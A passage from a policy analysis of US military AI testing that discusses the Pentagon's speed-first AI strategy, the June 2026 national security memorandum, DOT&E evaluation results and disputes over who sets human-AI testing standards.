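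The strategy does involve operators early, through continuous field experiments that put AI in their hands and gather feedback "within days not years". But it also orders the CDAO to track each system's usage and effect on the mission, and makes these the main basis for future funding. Usage is a poor measure of how well operators and AI work together. Suppose one group of analysts accepts all the classifier's labels and another turns the labels off over towns, where they are often wrong. The first group would have higher usage and probably more errors. A measure of mission impact could correct for this if it included the errors that got through.

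### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, extends the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several companies. It also says key guidance will be reviewed every year, which might help test rules keep up with new kinds of AI.

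Commentators have read the memorandum in different ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed, since it replaces a Biden administration memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* points to a passage that departs from the Trump administration's earlier guidance by requiring "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Both descriptions are fair, because the memorandum calls for agencies to adopt AI faster and to test it.

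According to the passage on testing, tests should assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. This is of limited help for human-centred testing, because an agency could test all five without having an operator use the system.

According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the memorandum gave agencies until October to develop standard methods for testing and validating national security AI. It also gave the Pentagon three months to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement. The standard methods could fill the gap that the manual leaves for generative AI if they include trials with operators, but if they cover only the models, agencies may treat a good benchmark score as sufficient. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen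 and Michael Horowitz, considers what Congress should do next.

### A tool for comparing people, AI and teams

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, called for a tool that compares humans, AI and human-AI teams. The manual does not spell out this comparison. If programmes shared one tool, they would not each need to build logging software, and their results would be easier to compare.

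The tool could not supply analysts or verified footage, which are usually the scarcest parts of a trial. It would also be of limited use if it gave only one score each for the human, the AI and the team, and left out the rates of correction and wrongful override for each type of terrain. If companies could tune their models to the tool's test cases, its scores would gradually lose their value.

Congress has considered giving the unit a larger role in testing through a pilot test and evaluation cell. In April 2025, DOT&E commented on the unit's draft report about the pilot, and in March 2026 it listed the work as still in progress.

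### The case for speed and the reply

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that forces using models "months or years old" will fall behind. His strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the department has never used AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

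There is a serious argument against long trials before fielding. Delaying a better classifier leaves analysts with a worse one, and the resulting deaths won't appear in any test report. A slow trial may also measure a model that its developer has already replaced, and soldiers who use a tool in the field may discover faults that a scripted trial would miss. DOT&E accepts part of this argument and wants to combine developmental and operational tests and use data from early fielding.

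Critics reply that quick fielding often leaves too little evidence to judge a system, and DOT&E's own report supports them. DOT&E published 28 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025. In ten of them, early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data for a full assessment. Of the 26 evaluations that judged the quality of testing, 16 found it adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. One cause of the shortfalls was a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

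The tests that did take place found plenty of problems:

| Result | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |

These systems include ships, missiles and radios as well as AI. The 2025 sample is also too small to show a decline, because four successes in 11 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 65%, which includes the earlier rate. But even at the earlier rates, about half the systems fell short in some way, and DOT&E lists deficient human systems integration and insufficient training among the common problems. If a department skipped these tests, its troops would discover the problems instead.

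The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth want him to reverse the cuts. They say he has given no analysis to justify them or support the claimed saving of more than $300 million a year. Their letter doesn't identify an AI system that failed because of the cuts, and such a case may take years to emerge. The sceptics' best evidence so far is therefore of reduced capacity, and the effect on AI in the field is still a prediction.

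Much of the disagreement is about whether field use can replace a trial. It can for finding faults that users notice, such as a confusing menu, but not for finding errors that they accept without noticing, because nobody reports those. The drone unit could partly satisfy both sides by fielding a new classifier within 30 days for tasks where a mistake would do little harm, while testers plant known errors among the labels. If analysts caught enough of the planted errors, the unit could extend the classifier to riskier tasks.

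### Who writes the standard

Harjani warned in Seoul that arguments over a standard can become arguments over who wrote it. The US strategy shows how this may happen inside one department. It makes delivery within 30 days a primary criterion for buying AI models, along with benchmarks of "model objectivity", which are meant to exclude ideological tuning. Operators' performance with a model is not a primary criterion. A company that has to choose between faster delivery and an interface that helps analysts spot errors therefore has a clear incentive to choose faster delivery.

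Several offices also have a claim to write the rules. DOT&E issues the operational manual, the research and engineering office publishes the developmental guidebooks, and the CDAO, which is also responsible for rapid deployment, has its own test frameworks. An office that has to deliver models quickly might prefer tests that are easy to automate, while testers might prefer elaborate trials that increase their budgets. Both motives are good reasons to have outsiders review a proposed standard, though neither proves the standard wrong.

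The same contest is harder to settle between countries. A government may reject a sensible test because a rival proposed it, or promote one that its own companies pass easily. Allies with different laws may also disagree about how many errors are acceptable, but they could still agree on how to count them. If British and Australian testers both reported the rates of correction and wrongful override, along with the number of analysts and the conditions of each trial, each country could set its own limits and still learn from the other's results.
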